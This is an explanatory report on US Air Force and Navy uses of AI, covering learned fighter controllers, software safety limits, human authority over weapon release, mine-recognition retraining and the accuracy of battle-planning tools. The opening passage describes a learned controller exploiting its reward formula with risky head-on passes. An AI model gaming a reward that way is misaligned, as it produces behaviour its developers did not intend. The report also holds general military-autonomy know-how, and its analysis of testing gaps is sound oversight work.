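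A real controller chooses among far more actions, and training may take millions of simulated flights. The network never receives an instruction such as "turn hard when the opponent is close". It learns whatever the formula rewards, including behavior the developers did not intend. If the formula rewards pointing the nose at the opponent and does not penalize flying too close, the network may learn head-on passes that no human pilot would risk.

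### From the simulator to the X-62A and VENOM

A controller that wins in simulation can fail in a real aircraft, where the engine responds late, sensors give noisy readings and the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Developers commonly vary the engine delay, sensor noise and aircraft weight during training so that the network does not depend on one exact value of each. They can then freeze the network's weights, run it on the aircraft's computers on the ground, and fly it with a pilot aboard. Where the real flight differs from the simulated one, they correct the simulator and train the network again.

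The Air Force does some of this flying with the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16D that first flew in 1992. Engineers built it to imitate the handling of other aircraft, and a later upgrade lets them load different control algorithms between flights, according to Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*. This made it convenient for testing learned controllers, which flew it in December 2022 and in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 the following year. A test pilot in the cockpit watches the software and can take over at any time.

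In April 2026 the X-62A's agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards others. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). This count does not show what share of attempts succeeded. The next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links.

VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) extends this work to several ordinary F-16s. The Air Force and DARPA started it under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme to build a larger fleet for testing AI pilots. Its kit connects an agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot uses a single switch to change between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026). Ground tests and simulation began in 2024. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses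 to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that the modified jets started flying in June 2026 and that an agent first controlled one in July.

DARPA will next use the jets to test agents in beyond-visual-range fights between groups of aircraft. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who then managed the DARPA programme, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it.

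### Programmed limits on a learned controller

A CCA has no pilot aboard to flip a switch, so it depends more on limits in its software. Conventional code between the network and the controls can check every command. The simplest check limits the size of a command. If the network commands a 9 g turn and the airframe can stand only 7 g at that speed and weight, the code passes on 7 g.

Other checks must act before the aircraft reaches a limit. If an aircraft must stay above 300 metres and, at its current rate of descent, would lose 400 metres while levelling off, the code must take over at 700 metres and fly a programmed recovery. Similar calculations can keep the aircraft inside its assigned airspace or away from other aircraft. Engineers should also include these rules in training, or the network may learn manoeuvres that the code then interrupts.

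The X-62A tested "enhanced safety rules" in April 2026 to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A speaker from Anduril has also suggested filtering out any command that would put an aircraft in an unsafe state (Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*). But an aircraft can stay within limits on height or turning force and still chase the wrong target.

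Conventional code can also be wrong. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. David Alexander, president of the General Atomics aircraft business, said the company had designed a new autopilot for hard manoeuvres and had flown it only about 43 times (Trimble, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026). Its standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties.

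Trimble describes the new one as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot. Software of this type works backwards through the equations of flight, from a desired motion to the control movements that would produce it. The equations need the correct weight, and if the software uses 3,600 kilograms for a 4,000-kilogram aircraft, it will command 10% too little force. Nothing in the company's explanation suggests that the autopilot used a neural network. Investigators identified the incorrect quantity, and the aircraft was flying again with corrected software by 21 May. A fault in a learned controller might have been much harder to find.

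### Which functions are learned, and who fires

The Air Force has not published which of the CCA's functions are learned and which are hand-written. The division between flight and mission autonomy is only a partial guide, because mission autonomy can contain scripted rules, neural networks or both.

| Function | What is public | Learned or hand-written? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable flight within safe limits | Safety-critical flight software; the YFQ-42 autopilot has programmed limits | Probably hand-written |
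| Turning an order into tactics | Mission software from competing companies | Unclear, possibly both |
| Identifying and tracking targets | Anduril's software took in a target track in the July test | Unclear |
| Deciding to release a weapon | Reserved for a human operator | Neither |
| Carrying out the release | "Autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" | Unclear |

The Air Force's announcement of the July test, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says that CCA will not use weapons autonomously and that the decision to release one stays "exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, however, Gen. Dale White said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits defined by the pilot.

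These statements are consistent if the pilot picks the target and the software handles only the approach, timing and launch. That matches Anduril's description of the July test in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026): the software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. But "parameters" could also cover an order to attack any hostile aircraft in a given area, in which case the software would choose the target.

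Even under the narrower reading, the operator may be too far away to see the target and have to rely on the software and sensors. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger, who works on the programme at Air Combat Command, said that autonomous systems could identify threats and recommend attacks, while operators would confirm that a target was hostile and authorise the shot. McMullen's team required its agents to ask permission even for simulated shots. Borger attributed the requirement for human approval to Directive 3000.09, though the directive also provides a process for approving weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

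The commitment also depends on communications. If an enemy jams the data link, a CCA that needs permission cannot fire. Commanders in a long war might then want to loosen the rule, and they might need only a software update to do it.

### The AI Accelerator

The Air Force and MIT set up the AI Accelerator in 2019 to move university research towards military use. Most of its projects are earlier in development than the CCA, and many have nothing to do with weapons. Its magnetic navigation and radar-image projects use neural networks for quite different purposes.

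Magnetic navigation could give an aircraft its position when an enemy jams GPS. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others, and an aircraft with a magnetometer can compare its readings with a map of these variations. But the aircraft's own metal and electrical systems also produce a field. If the sensor reads 50,430 nanotesla, with 50,000 from the Earth's main field and 310 from the aircraft, only the remaining 120 can be matched to the map.

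A network can estimate the aircraft's own magnetic field from the readings of several magnetometers, the aircraft's electrical currents and its movements. Conventional navigation software can then subtract that field and match the remainder to a magnetic map. The crew uses the resulting position without approving each estimate. Testers can measure the error directly by flying with GPS switched on and comparing the two positions.

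The radar project, Multimodal Vision for Synthetic Aperture Radar, works with radar that combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. The images are speckled and hard for people to read, and the same vehicle can look quite different from another angle. Labelled examples are scarce, so researchers try to supplement them with other sources, such as ordinary photographs of the same scene. An analyst can check the recogniser's output against the radar image, but this is less useful than checking against a photograph because the analyst may not be able to recognise the object either.

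Both projects may have ended. The research menu on the DAF AI Accelerator website lists 14 projects but neither of these, though both still appear in the site map. The listed projects include work on teams of agents in crowded airspace and a project on explainable AI.

### The acquisition guidebook

The Air Force and MIT also wrote an *AI Acquisition Guidebook*, published in 2022. It guides a programme manager through defining the problem, planning the contract and specifying what the supplier must deliver. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, calls it the most structured process available to a programme manager in any of the services. In one exercise, teams work out what is causing a capability gap before they look for a solution, which might show that they do not need AI.

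Specifying deliverables early helps oversight because the Air Force can much more easily ask for a record of how a supplier trained a network, or the results of its failed tests, before signing the contract than after an accident. But the guidebook is informal advice, not an Air Force instruction, so no programme office has to follow it. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, says that offices use it inconsistently for this reason.

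## Navy projects on the public record

Ordinary radio signals fade within a few metres in seawater, so nobody can watch or correct an underwater drone's neural network while it searches for mines. The Navy collects the drone's data and updates the network between missions. Finding out why a drone missed a mine therefore depends on a record of which version it carried. Project AMMO, which retrains mine recognisers, has made new versions much quicker to produce, so that record is now more important.

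### Project AMMO

The Navy started AMMO, which usually stands for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations, in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. That autumn the unit signed agreements with five companies (Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases) for tools to monitor, retrain and deliver models. Other developers, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, make the recognition models themselves, according to ExecutiveBiz. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes these as computer-vision models, so they are very likely neural networks.

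The project uses camera images and side-scan sonar. A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to both sides of the drone and records how strongly the echoes return. Each pulse gives one line of an image, and the lines build up into a picture of the seabed as the drone moves forward. An object standing up from the bottom blocks the sound behind it and leaves a dark shadow, and the length of the shadow gives the object's height:

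height = drone's height above the seabed × shadow length / distance along the seabed to the far end of the shadow

If the drone is 5 metres up and a 2-metre shadow ends 22 metres away, the object is about 0.45 metres tall. The network can learn from labelled images what sort of shadow a particular mine casts, without being given this formula.

Sailors review images from the drones before the Navy clears a shipping zone. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg in 2024 that the software had halved the time needed to search the sea floor, and that missions were two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors. He gave no figure for missed mines. Like TITAN's analysts, the sailors may never see what the software filters out.

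### The retraining cycle

A recogniser trained over sand may do badly over rock or debris, and enemies also change their mines. Marine life clutters coastal waters and makes targets harder to pick out, according to the Navy SBIR research solicitation *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*.

The cycle starts with data from a mission. Before producing an output, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called a vector, and similar images usually get similar vectors. If many vectors from a new mission lie far from those of the training images, the network is processing unfamiliar kinds of images, even if its confidence scores stay high. Fiddler AI's tool monitors vectors for this kind of drift, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*. Arize AI's tool groups similar data together, which can help developers spot a new type of target,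 according to a companion entry, *Arize Ai — AMMO*.

People then have to label the new images, a step not described in these catalogue entries. An expert can mark a suspicious shape in a sonar image, but confirming that it is a mine may take a diver or a drone with a camera. Labelled images of enemy mines are scarce because a navy seldom gets to run its sonar over one and confirm what it was. The Navy is trying to gather more data at sea. In March 2026 the company Applied Intuition (2026) announced that it had delivered the Data Edge Collection Kit, which collects data for developing AI and autonomous systems.

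Developers commonly retrain a network by starting from its existing weights and training it on a mix of old and new images. The old images matter because a network trained further on Iranian mines alone can get worse at recognising Russian ones. The test should therefore cover both types of mine, with images not used in training.

Even a perfect test score is weak evidence when the test has few images. A network that finds only 86% of mines of a new type would still find the mine in all 20 images of a 20-image test about one time in twenty, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. The Defense Innovation Unit wants the pipeline to let the department validate models quickly, but its catalogue entries do not specify how many images a test should include or what score a model needs.

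Finally, engineers shrink the network to fit the drone's small computer. Latent AI's tool does this partly by storing the weights less precisely, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO*. A weight of 0.4137 might become 0.41, for example. When the drone surfaces, the Navy can then send it the new model remotely.

### From six months to six days

Operators of Lionfish, a small underwater drone, used to have to pull out its software and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. Taylor (2024) reports in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* that Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, gave this account at a 2024 trade show.

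The Navy tried the new cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023. The team collected sensor data, trained models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. Delivering a model to a drone now takes six days instead of six months, and retraining takes six days instead of 12 months, according to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. Marine Corps Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at the Defense Innovation Unit, also put delivery time at less than a week.

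The unit itself reported a 97% cut in update time at that exercise. Six days is about 3% of six months, so this is the same change expressed as a percentage. The figures therefore probably come from one exercise and do not confirm each other. They also measure only speed, so a model that arrives in six days could still be worse than the one it replaces.

The Navy has kept paying for the work. The five prototype contracts were together worth up to $7.5 million, and Domino won another $16.5 million in April 2025 to manage the tools as a single system. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) shows that the Navy awarded $16.6 million for the first year of the latest contract, and that the often-cited total of up to $99.7 million depends on four one-year options that run to April 2031.

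That notice describes the purchase only as "machine learning" and does not mention AMMO or mines. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Military Times, connects the contract to mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, gave Reuters a hypothetical example in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. The Navy did not immediately comment. The contract is evidence that the Navy wants to retrain models this quickly, but it does not show that retrained models have found mines in the strait.

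### Which version was aboard

With a new version of its recogniser every six days, a drone could use about 60 in a year, compared with perhaps two under the old cycle. The fleet is also growing. The manufacturer, HII, finished its 42nd Lionfish at the end of 2025, and the programme could reach 200, according to Seapower's *HII Awarded Option Year Contract for U.S. Navy Lionfish Unmanned Undersea Vehicle Production* (2026). Drones surface at different times, so several versions may be in use on the same day.

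A useful record would identify the exact network file on each drone, the images used to train it, its test results and the score at which it reported a possible mine. The exact file matters because the shrunken network differs slightly from the one developers trained. Rounding the weights could lower a borderline object's score from 0.61 to 0.59, so a drone with a threshold of 0.6 would no longer report it, and tests on the original network would not reveal the change.

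A system ashore can record which version of the network the Navy sent to a drone, but investigators can confirm which version the drone ran only from its own log, which may be lost if the drone sinks. They also need the images that the network dismissed, to run them through the same version again. In *Mean time to effect* (2026), Domino describes AMMO's output as "audit-ready" but does not list what the system records.

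Formal approval could also slow the cycle. Courtney reports that an authority to operate, the security approval that software needs on a military network, routinely takes three to six months or longer. A six-day update would achieve little if each new model then had to wait months for approval, so the Navy may have approved the pipeline as a whole. In that case, the pipeline's own tests would be the main check on each model.

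### Task Force 59

On 9 September 2021 the Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain to bring uncrewed vessels and AI into its operations in the Middle East, according to Binnie's *5th Fleet sets up task force to integrate AI and unmanned assets*. The Navy wanted to watch more of the sea than crewed ships could cover. The task force bought or hired commercial vessels and used software to flag unusual behaviour in their sensor data.

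Courtney calls this "AI-driven anomaly detection" but does not explain the method. One common approach is to train a network on past ship movements and have it predict where each ship will go next. A cargo ship travelling at 12 knots should cover two nautical miles in ten minutes. If it covers only half a mile, the prediction is off by 1.5 miles. The software would flag the ship if predictions on that route are normally within 0.3 miles. The ship might be meeting a smuggler or have engine trouble, so somebody has to find out which.

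In a 2022 exercise, the vessels identified training targets and sent the information to command centres ashore, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). The Navy said the extra sensors could help it position crewed ships to respond faster. These reports are easier to check than reports of possible mines, because the command centre can look at other sensors or send a ship.

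Records for this software would have to include both the model version and what counted as normal at the time. War in the Gulf has disrupted shipping, so a network trained on peacetime traffic might flag almost every vessel. If the Navy retrains it on wartime traffic, the same manoeuvre could raise a flag one week and not the next.

The task force reached full operational capability by January 2023, after its vessels had spent more than 30,000 hours at sea, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy's Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* (2023). In June 2026, one of its Corsair vessels helped recover two service members after an Army helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz. In July, three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. US Central Command confirmed the strike, but Military Times does not attribute it to the task force by name or explain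 which of the vessels' functions used AI. Stone points out in *Spotlight on sea drones after unmanned rescue of US helicopter crew* that the military classifies much of what it develops in this field.

### Project Overmatch and the common combat system

Project Overmatch, which the Navy began in 2020, is a data network and a set of software tools. It can carry many models but is not itself a model. It aims to connect ships, aircraft and uncrewed vehicles so that they can share sensor data and coordinate attacks. The inputs, the outputs and the decisions a person makes depend on the application. Its Overmatch Software Armory is a development environment on Amazon's cloud for secret data, according to an AWS blog post. Courtney reports that the Navy used the armory to give entrants in an early prize contest access to government datasets.

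Ships and drones often lose their connection to such a network. In January 2024, partly to support Overmatch, the Defense Innovation Unit awarded three prototype agreements for a shared database that would let uncrewed systems keep working with poor or no communications. The unit's announcement, *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions*, describes the purpose as sharing sensor data among devices in the field.

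Sharing also creates a record-keeping problem, because a drone that has been out of contact for three weeks may still be running an old model when it adds its detections to the database. If the old model labeled an object a rock and a newer model labeled it a mine, the crew would need to see which version produced each label.

The Navy also wants all its surface warships to share one combat system. A combat system merges reports from radar, sonar and other sensors into tracks and helps the crew assign weapons to them. The software is to come from the Forge, a government-owned software factory, which is a permanent team with shared tools for building, testing and releasing updates. A counterpart called the Foundry handles the hardware. Courtney, drawing on a 2022 Navy document, presents both as a foundation for future AI across ship classes, but this does not show that neural networks already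 help assign weapons.

A common system would make software versions easier to trace. If one ship's software misread a radar track, the Navy could look up which other ships had the same release and warn them. But a single error could also reach the whole surface fleet.

### Classifying sounds for submarines

A submarine mostly listens, because sending out sound pulses would give away its position. Its sonar software separates the incoming noise by frequency, and machinery shows up as steady tones. For example, a five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces a tone at 10 hertz. A neural network could learn to identify whether such patterns come from merchant ships, fishing boats or submarines, and the sonar operator would check its classification against the recording.

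Courtney mentions a Navy classifier of this kind, but only to illustrate that it and an Air Force aircraft tracker would need different evidence. He names no programme and gives no launch date or status. Labelled data would probably be even scarcer than for mines, since recordings of a particular foreign submarine are rare and the crew can seldom confirm what they heard. A submarine may also go weeks without transmitting, so the developers might not get a record of the network's mistakes until the boat returns.

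### The strategy of July 2026

In July 2026 Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao published a strategy that makes speed of adaptation a central measure for all of these efforts. Its five-step cycle, which runs from collecting data to using the results in operations and feeding the lessons back, closely resembles AMMO's. According to MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*, the Navy is supposed to turn its existing inventory of AI tools into an authoritative registry by the end of December 2026. It plans to demonstrate sending operational data back from the field by the end of March 2027. Together these could show which models exist and how they behave in use, if the registry lists individual versions as well as products.

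The strategy also loosens control over changes. It would "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A new AI War Council is to approve some wartime changes to AI deployment authorities in advance, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Separately, the Navy's February 2026 Fighting Instructions introduced "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which will define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do without waiting for orders.

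Advance permission makes sense for vessels that lose contact with headquarters. It also means the officer who approves a particular model may be far junior to the people who authorised such changes months earlier. To trace an error, the Navy would need to record both decisions, along with the model version and the autonomy level in force at the time.

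## What tests and trials have measured

The Navy has published how quickly it can retrain a mine recogniser, but not how many mines the recogniser misses. Public results from other military trials have similar gaps. Officials have released the score of a set of simulated dogfights, some timings and percentages from planning experiments, and a few accuracy figures for target recognition. Most of these numbers come from the organisations that ran the trials, and they are rarely published with the number of cases scored or a definition of success.

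### The simulated dogfights of 2020

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether software could win a close-range air fight, and to persuade fighter pilots to trust it. Eight teams built controllers for a simulated F-16. The controllers flew first against five opponent algorithms, according to Host, in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*, and eventually against each other. The company Heron Systems won with a controller it had trained by reinforcement learning. On 20 August 2020, that controller beat a human F-16 pilot in all five of their fights in a virtual-reality simulator, DARPA (2020) reported.

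The pilot, call sign "Banger", was a strong opponent. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The software won all five fights, which would happen only one time in 32 if the two sides were evenly matched, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But another pilot might have found a weakness that he did not.

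The simulation also favoured the software by giving it perfect information about both aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the software's aim "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat training. Accurate information matters a great deal in a real gun fight. If shells take half a second to reach a jet crossing at 200 metres per second, the pilot has to aim 100 metres ahead of it. A 5% error in the jet's estimated speed would put the shells 5 metres off, about half the wingspan of an F-16.

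The contest was a simple one-on-one fight with forward guns, which DefenseMirror's *AI Pilot Shoots Down Top F-16 Pilot in DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) likened to a Second World War dogfight. It did not involve long-range missiles, jamming or other aircraft, which are central to modern air combat.

### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School then moved learned controllers into a real jet, the X-62A. Developers loaded their software in early December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. It practised defensive manoeuvres first, then exchanges at 1,200 miles an hour, less than half a mile from the F-16, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*.

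Officials did not disclose who won. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, told reporters in April 2024 that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing". He said the purpose was to show that the team could safely test AI agents in air combat, Defense One (2024) reported. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called dogfighting "the problem to solve" before testing other autonomous systems, according to the U.S. Air Force. DARPA's programme page, *ACE*, notes that the combat flights continued in 2024 but gives no score for those either.

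This answer is reasonable if the flights were a safety trial. A win would also be hard to interpret without the starting positions and the rules of the fight. But a safety trial should come with safety results, and few are public. The main one is that the safety pilots aboard never had to take over from the software, according to AVweb. Public accounts don't give the number of fights or how close the software came to breaking a rule, such as the minimum distance between aircraft.

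Twenty-one flights, like a 20-image test of a mine recogniser, are too few to show that failures would be rare. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team also made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the course of those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The flights are therefore better evidence of the team's ability to change and fly learned software safely than of any one version's reliability.

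The tests did not clear a learned controller for ordinary service either. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, Breaking Defense reported. One difficulty is that engineers often cannot tell why such a controller took a particular action.

### The DASH planning experiments

The Air Force has published more numbers about planning software. Since April 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and a military coding team build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated war. The Air Force has not named the companies, and its descriptions do not show which tools used neural networks, though its warnings about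 errors by language models suggest that some did.

Most of the published results appear in articles by Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the Air Force wing whose squadron hosts the experiments. Her articles are closer to announcements than to test reports.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI | Quality reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the actions possible against a target or other object | Used as the baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid options | Errors "on par" with people's |
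| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par", but some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% workable for people, 97% for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking, by one officer's account | Five or six taskings in that time | No figure |
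| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In DASH 1, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill between groups, but the battle managers had had some practice by the second scenario. Testers could separate the effects of practice and software by giving half the teams the software first. Henley does not mention such a step, so practice may account for part of the seven-fold gain, though probably not most of it.

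"On par" is also ambiguous. If it means that the software and the people had the same error rate, then software that produces three times as many valid options also produces three times as many wrong ones, which someone has to find.

The speed gain reported for DASH 2 depends heavily on what one counts. The software took eight seconds, and people took sixteen minutes, which is 120 times as long. The software also produced more plans, so Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that it was about 400 times faster per plan. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the gain at sixteen-fold in a statement published by DefenseScoop. He may have been averaging over all the tools or including the time people took to use them.

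None of these ratios includes the time needed to check the plans properly. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem. One tool in the experiment had a validity of 70%. A tool with that validity that produced 300 solutions per problem would give the commander about 90 bad options for each one. At 20 seconds per solution, checking all 300 would take 100 minutes, while people needed 16 minutes to write three plans themselves. A shorter ranked list would help only if the ranking put the bad options near the bottom.

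Henley adds that one change to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, but nobody tested that version in the experiment.

The errors in the bad plans were not obvious. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud cover, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A reviewer would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to notice the mistake. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to improve.

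### How far the 97% figure goes

DASH 3 seems to show that improvement. According to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, its testers judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. The planning problems included long-range attacks, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to other bases. Ohlund said his team had seen no hallucinations (plausible but false output).

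But the experiment did not properly retest the fault with clouds. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Responding correctly to a closed airfield does not show that a tool would avoid sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had put participants under time pressure and set them problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, including data on missiles and jammers, which people forgot but the best tools retained. The data were unclassified approximations, unlike those the battle managers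 normally use. The human score of 48% therefore probably understates what an experienced staff would achieve on its own networks.

The winning company had also prepared its data unusually well, standardising the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, new and contradictory reports would keep arriving, and someone would have to keep repeating that preparation.

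Another problem is that the Air Force published only the best tool's score. Suppose six equally good tools each produce workable plans 70% of the time, and testers score 30 plans from each. The best of the six will typically score about 80% by luck. Such luck would not turn 70% into 97%, but it may account for some of the lead. The other tools' scores would help an outsider judge how much. Neither account reports how many plans the judges scored or whether they knew which ones people had written.

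The comparison also leaves out the Air Force's intended approach, in which a person edits the software's plan. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output to Henley as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The most relevant measures would be the share of plans that were workable after a person revised them and the total time taken. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating a course of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

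### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the three tasks in an experiment called MASH, in which tools from different companies passed their results to one another. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The teams had also practiced for a week, and developers sitting behind them had been fixing the tools.

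Connecting tools can compound their errors. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final plan is right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The key measure is therefore the quality of the finished plans, but no figure for it is available. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that "data analysis is ongoing" and described only early trends in speed and the number of options.

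The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026, with more realistic scenarios and rules of engagement that changed during the fight. Software measured the battle managers' performance with and without the new tools and immediately showed the results to them and the companies. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, by Henley, gives the date of the event but none of the performance numbers.

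### Accuracy in recognising targets

Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Project Maven's software about 60%, according to a 2024 Bloomberg report relayed by the Kyiv Independent. These look like hit rates, the share of real tanks that each found. A hit rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because software that labelled every object a tank would have a hit rate of 100%.

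The figures also do not show whether the software is useful. If soldiers miss 16% of tanks, software misses 40%, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 6% (0.16 × 0.40), so together they would find about 94%. If both tend to miss the same half-hidden tanks, the software would add much less.

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a more worrying result. He said an experimental recogniser did well in ideal conditions but failed after a small change, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* explains that developers had trained it to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle, and testers then gave it several missiles seen from almost directly overhead. The recogniser was right about 25% of the time,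 though its scores indicated about 90%.

An operator who saw 100 labels scored at 0.9 would expect 10 to be wrong, but about 75 were. Raising the alert threshold to 0.85 would not remove the wrong labels, because their scores are above it. Testers can detect this fault by grouping labels with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct, but only if they have labelled images from the new angle. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong", a quotation Air Force Times repeated in 2026.

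Both results are old, and image recognition has improved greatly since. No newer accuracy figure for Maven or for an Air Force recogniser seems to be public, although CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview by a Washington research institute, notes that the government and industry now share more about the platform than ever. What they share is often about efficiency. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the Army, in exercises with Maven, matched the best artillery efficiency in recent history using nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That result doesn't show whether the software identified targets correctly.

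### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose drone images show 10,000 objects, of which 10 are missile launchers. A detector that finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag nine or ten launchers and about 100 other objects.

true alerts = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

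share of alerts that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The analyst gets about 109 alerts, and about 100 of them are for buses, tractors or other objects, because the 1% error rate applies to nearly a thousand times as many objects as the 95% rate does.

The same detector could look excellent in a test. With 5,000 pictures of launchers and 5,000 of other vehicles, it would give 4,750 true alerts and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be right. The result would differ only because launchers are more common in the test. A claim that "99% of detections were correct" is therefore of little use unless the testers also report what share of the objects were targets.

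Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the score needed for an alert, but the system then misses more real targets. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%, the analyst would get 7 true alerts and 10 false ones, and would miss three of the ten launchers. Adding a second sensor can work better. If a radio receiver with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate checked each of the 109 alerts, about 9 true alerts and 1 false one would remain. That calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but an enemy can fool both by parking a dummy launcher next to a transmitter.

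### Rare failures, deception and unpublished results

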